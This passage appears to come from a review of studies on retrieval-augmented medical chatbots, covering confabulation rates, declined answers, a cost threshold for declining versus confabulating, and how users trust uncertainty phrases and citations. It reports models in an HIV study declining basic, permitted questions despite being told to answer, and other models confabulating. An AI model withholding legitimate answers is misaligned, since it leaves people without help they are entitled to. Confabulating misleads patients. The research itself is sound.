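Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested newer models on Germany's guideline for oral cancer. They wrote 50 questions that the guideline answers and gave them to five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without the five most relevant passages. In both conditions, they gave the models the same instructions, which included being open about uncertainty. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each response with the guideline's answer.

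With the passages, the average share of responses containing a confabulation fell from 42% to 4%. The share fell in all five models, from 28% to 4% in GPT-5 and from 64% to 4% in Qwen3. On 25 further questions, the average fell from 32% to 1%. These results suggest that the benefit of retrieval in the Japanese study extends beyond models from 2024, at least on questions the documents cover.

The prompt's request for recommendation grades "where possible" may have made the unaided models look worse, because a model without the guideline has to recall the grade, invent it or leave it out. About a third of the questions were about recommendations and their grades.

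Human experts were supposed to grade the responses without knowing which models had used the guideline. But they guessed which models had used it correctly 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations, so their expectations could have influenced their grades. Vollmer and colleagues therefore put more weight on the automated judge and the search records. They acknowledge that the judge could share the experts' bias, because they validated its scores against the same experts' grades.

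The main limitation is that every question had an answer in the guideline. The search found 92% of the relevant sections, so some responses must have lacked the right text, but the paper does not report those responses separately. The experiment shows that a guideline reduces confabulation on questions it answers, but does not test whether a model with the guideline admits that an answer is missing.

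*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) included questions that its reference documents did not cover. The researchers gave two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's medical model MedGemma 27B, excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines on HIV. They told the models to "say so and answer using best medical judgment" if the excerpts were insufficient, which is the combined rule with a duty to disclose.

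Some responses noted the gap and then answered the question, as the prompt told them to. Others noted the gap but declined to answer. One of the declined questions was about the main types of cell that HIV infects, a basic fact that a guideline for practising doctors has little reason to include. The paper does not report how many responses were of each kind, so its results cannot show how often the models disclosed gaps or how accurate their answers were afterwards.

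Retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. After the researchers excluded the questions on which the models had reported a gap, retrieval raised Llama's scores on the two harder sets and lowered them on basic questions, while MedGemma improved on only one of the three sets. Part of the original loss therefore came from questions the guidelines did not cover. But the exclusions relied on the models' own reports, so any gap the models did not report stayed in the results.

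Retrieval did not change the score for potential harm either, but this is weak evidence that it made no difference to safety. GPT-4o assigned the scores, and on nine responses from other models in the study, its safety ratings averaged 1.2 points higher than those of four doctors, on a scale from 0 to 5.

In a small study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, a model given reference material failed to disclose gaps in its knowledge. For *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), Donner, Knauer and colleagues had patients ask questions before hip replacement surgery. A doctor typed each question into ChatGPT and read the response aloud. Twelve patients asked the ordinary version 39 questions, and another twelve asked 52 of a version that had the hospital's own FAQ document.

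Doctors found confabulations in 15 of the 39 unaided responses and 5 of the 52 grounded ones. In four of those five, the document lacked the information the patient had asked for. The prompt restricted ChatGPT to the document but included no instructions for when the answer was missing. The Japanese prompt explicitly allowed the model to say it did not know, and the service-based chatbots declined every question their reference material did not cover. The difference in prompts is a plausible cause of the different results, although the models, documents and search software also differed.

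The paper does not report how many of the 52 questions fell outside the document, so the four confabulations are hard to interpret. If there were only four, ChatGPT confabulated on all of them, but if there were 20, it handled most of them well.

The doctors rated two of the five grounded confabulations as "alarming", their most serious category, compared with one of the 15 unaided ones. These numbers are too small to show that grounding makes the remaining errors more serious. The two groups also had different patients asking different questions, and the researchers filled the groups in order instead of assigning patients at random.

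### How much worse a confabulation has to be

A chatbot that declines more often prevents some confabulations but also withholds some good answers. The Japanese study's figures can be used to estimate when this is worthwhile. Suppose that a declined answer costs one unit, a confabulation costs *c* units, and any other answer costs nothing. Over all 62 questions, the service-based GPT-4 declined 40 and never confabulated, for a total cost of 40. Unaided GPT-4 never declined and confabulated 23 times, for a total cost of 23*c*. The service-based chatbot is better when

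23*c* > 40

*c* > 40/23 ≈ 1.7

The threshold is 1.6 if the unaided rate is rounded to 40%, as in the paper's summary, and 1.74 if it is not. A confabulation therefore has to be a little less than twice as bad as a declined answer. On the earlier scale, where a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k*, *c* equals *k* + 1, so the unrounded threshold is *k* = 0.74, far below the penalty of 4 in the commercial audit.

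The result depends heavily on the mix of covered and uncovered questions, which the researchers split evenly. On the covered questions, the service-based GPT-4 declined 9 and the unaided model confabulated on 12, so the threshold is 9/12, or 0.75. Grounding is better here even if a confabulation is no worse than a declined answer, because it produced more answers without a confabulation (22 compared with 19). On the uncovered questions, the service-based GPT-4 declined all 31. This avoided the unaided model's 11 confabulations but also deprived patients of its 20 other answers, so the threshold is 31/11, or 2.8.

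If a share *u* of all questions is uncovered and the chatbots behave as they did in the study, the threshold is

*c* = (9(1 − *u*) + 31*u*) / (12(1 − *u*) + 11*u*) = (9 + 22*u*) / (12 − *u*)

| Share of questions not covered | How many times worse a confabulation must be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 75% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2.8 |

Below about 13%, grounding is better even if the two errors are equally bad. A health service could therefore improve the trade-off by adding pages on subjects people often ask about. The Charité doctors did something similar after their study, when they used the confabulations to improve their document.

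These thresholds are approximate. With 62 questions, sampling error alone means the unaided model's true confabulation rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 50%, which would put the threshold for the even split between about 2.5 and 1.3. The same calculation gives 1.4 for GPT-3.5. The calculation also treats vague answers, such as the reply that garlic "is said to have" preventive effects, as harmless. Because the unaided models answered more questions, they had more chances to be vague, so the true threshold may be lower.

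A single value of *c* also hides large differences between questions. A made-up hospital name may lead to one wasted phone call, which is not much worse than having no answer. A double dose of a painkiller could seriously harm a child, and most parents would put *c* far above 2.8. But declining can also be dangerous. If a child has already swallowed several tablets, replying "the leaflet does not cover this" wastes time unless the assistant also tells the parent to call for emergency help.

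The HIV study and the commercial audit scored missing answers so differently that the same cautious model could look dangerous in the first and safe in the second. When a model produced no response at all, the HIV study's automated judge gave it 0 for safety, the worst possible score. In the audit, an abstention scored better than any wrong answer.

### When the documents do not mention a hazard

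Truthfully admitting a gap in the reference material can still lead to a dangerous decision. Suppose the parent asks whether the child can take the painkiller with an allergy medicine that is not on the leaflet's list of medicines to avoid. If the model replies, "The leaflet lists no problem with that combination," the reply is accurate, but the parent may read it as permission. The manufacturer may never have tested the combination, or researchers may have discovered a problem after the leaflet was printed.

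Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that the response would have mentioned a real hazard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the combination is harmful, and let *m* be the probability that the response would mention the harm if it existed. If the response mentions none, the remaining probability of harm is

0.1(1 − *m*) / (0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.9)

With *m* = 0.95, this is about 0.6%, so the omission is reassuring. With *m* = 0.5, it is 5.3%, and with *m* = 0, it is still 10%, so the parent has learned nothing from the omission. A leaflet written only for adults may have an *m* close to zero for risks that affect only children.

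Retrieval lowers *m*, because the document has to mention the hazard, the search has to find the passage, and the model has to report it. If a document lists half of all real hazards and the search finds 92% of the relevant passages, as in the German study, *m* is at most 0.46. The user sees only that the assistant found nothing and cannot tell which step failed.

In the Japanese study, the service-based GPT-4 declined 40 questions, but the service's website covered nine of them (23%). That share would rise to about 72% if the website covered 90% of the questions. A patient who asks about a symptom and is told that the national cancer service has no information on it might conclude that the symptom is harmless.

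A better response would distinguish what the model found from what the document contains, and both from what is medically true: "I found nothing about this combination in the leaflet. That does not mean it is safe, so please ask a pharmacist first." This wording is only a suggestion, since none of these medical studies tested whether it changes what people do.

An assistant can also miss a warning when its answer has no gap to disclose. Suppose someone asks for the adult dose for their grandmother without mentioning that she takes a blood thinner. The search returns the passage with the dose, and the model correctly answers 400 mg. The warning about blood thinners is on another page, and nothing in the question would lead the search to it. The passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because it answers the question as asked. The measures described earlier would count this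 response as a success.

One of the confabulations that the Charité doctors rated alarming involved a similar omission. A patient asked what happens if the new hip dislocates. The response described scans after doctors put the joint back in place but left out the X-ray they must take beforehand to rule out a fracture. A test for this kind of error would have to remove warnings from documents and then ask questions to which the warnings are relevant, which none of the four medical studies did.

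Refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance. If a model refuses to explain how to poison someone, giving it a document that contains the answer does not make the request more acceptable. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make them less safe, even when a safe model receives safe documents. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that admits gaps in its knowledge will also refuse harmful requests, and needs to test the two behaviors separately.

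### What people do with disclosures and citations

Many people now see AI-written medical answers without looking for them. Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) ran over 11,000 real search queries through Google in seven countries, and 51% of the health queries returned an AI-written answer. If an answer admits what it does not know, whether that protects these people depends on how they respond.

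Openly expressed doubt can help. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Responses that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the system and more likely to answer correctly.

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after a phrase that admitted "some uncertainty" and then offered a guess, and 68% after "I would answer it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 68% is far too large for that.

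These experiments tested doubt about an answer, which differs from a statement that a document doesn't contain the answer. The parent might read "The leaflet has no dose for children, but the usual dose is 100 mg" as a warning followed by a confident answer, and rely on the 100 mg as much as they would without the warning.

Visual signals of doubt have had less consistent effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that showed uncertainty at different levels of detail. Participants' confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly across these conditions, but the display that marked individual words made people more likely to agree with the AI. Showing uncertainty in more detail may therefore make some users more willing to accept an answer.

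Li and Aral found the opposite effect on trust in an experiment with 4,927 Americans. Highlighting uncertain passages in color lowered trust in AI search results, including those about healthcare and vaccines. Highlighting both confident and uncertain passages also lowered trust, but by less. Participants who saw the highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results. If people respond the same way when an assistant admits it doesn't know something, they may trust it less without looking for a better source.

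Citations can have the opposite problem, since they make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. In the same experiment, broken or made-up reference links raised average trust about as much as valid ones did. However, the effect varied by subject and was not statistically significant for the questions about healthcare and vaccine schedules, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that fake references make people trust medical answers. Participants with references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so some may have been trying to check the sources.

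Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, likewise found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed that the citations were irrelevant, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could identify whether a doctor or an AI had written a medical answer only about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The hip patients in Berlin reported high satisfaction even in the group whose responses contained 15 confabulations, but the doctor in the room corrected every error before the consultation ended.

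None of these experiments followed people after an assistant declined to answer, so it is unclear how many would ask a pharmacist and how many would try another chatbot. On the Japanese figures, about seven of the 23 confabulations that grounding prevented would return if half the people whose questions the service-based GPT-4 declined then asked the unaided model, and it confabulated at the same rates as before.
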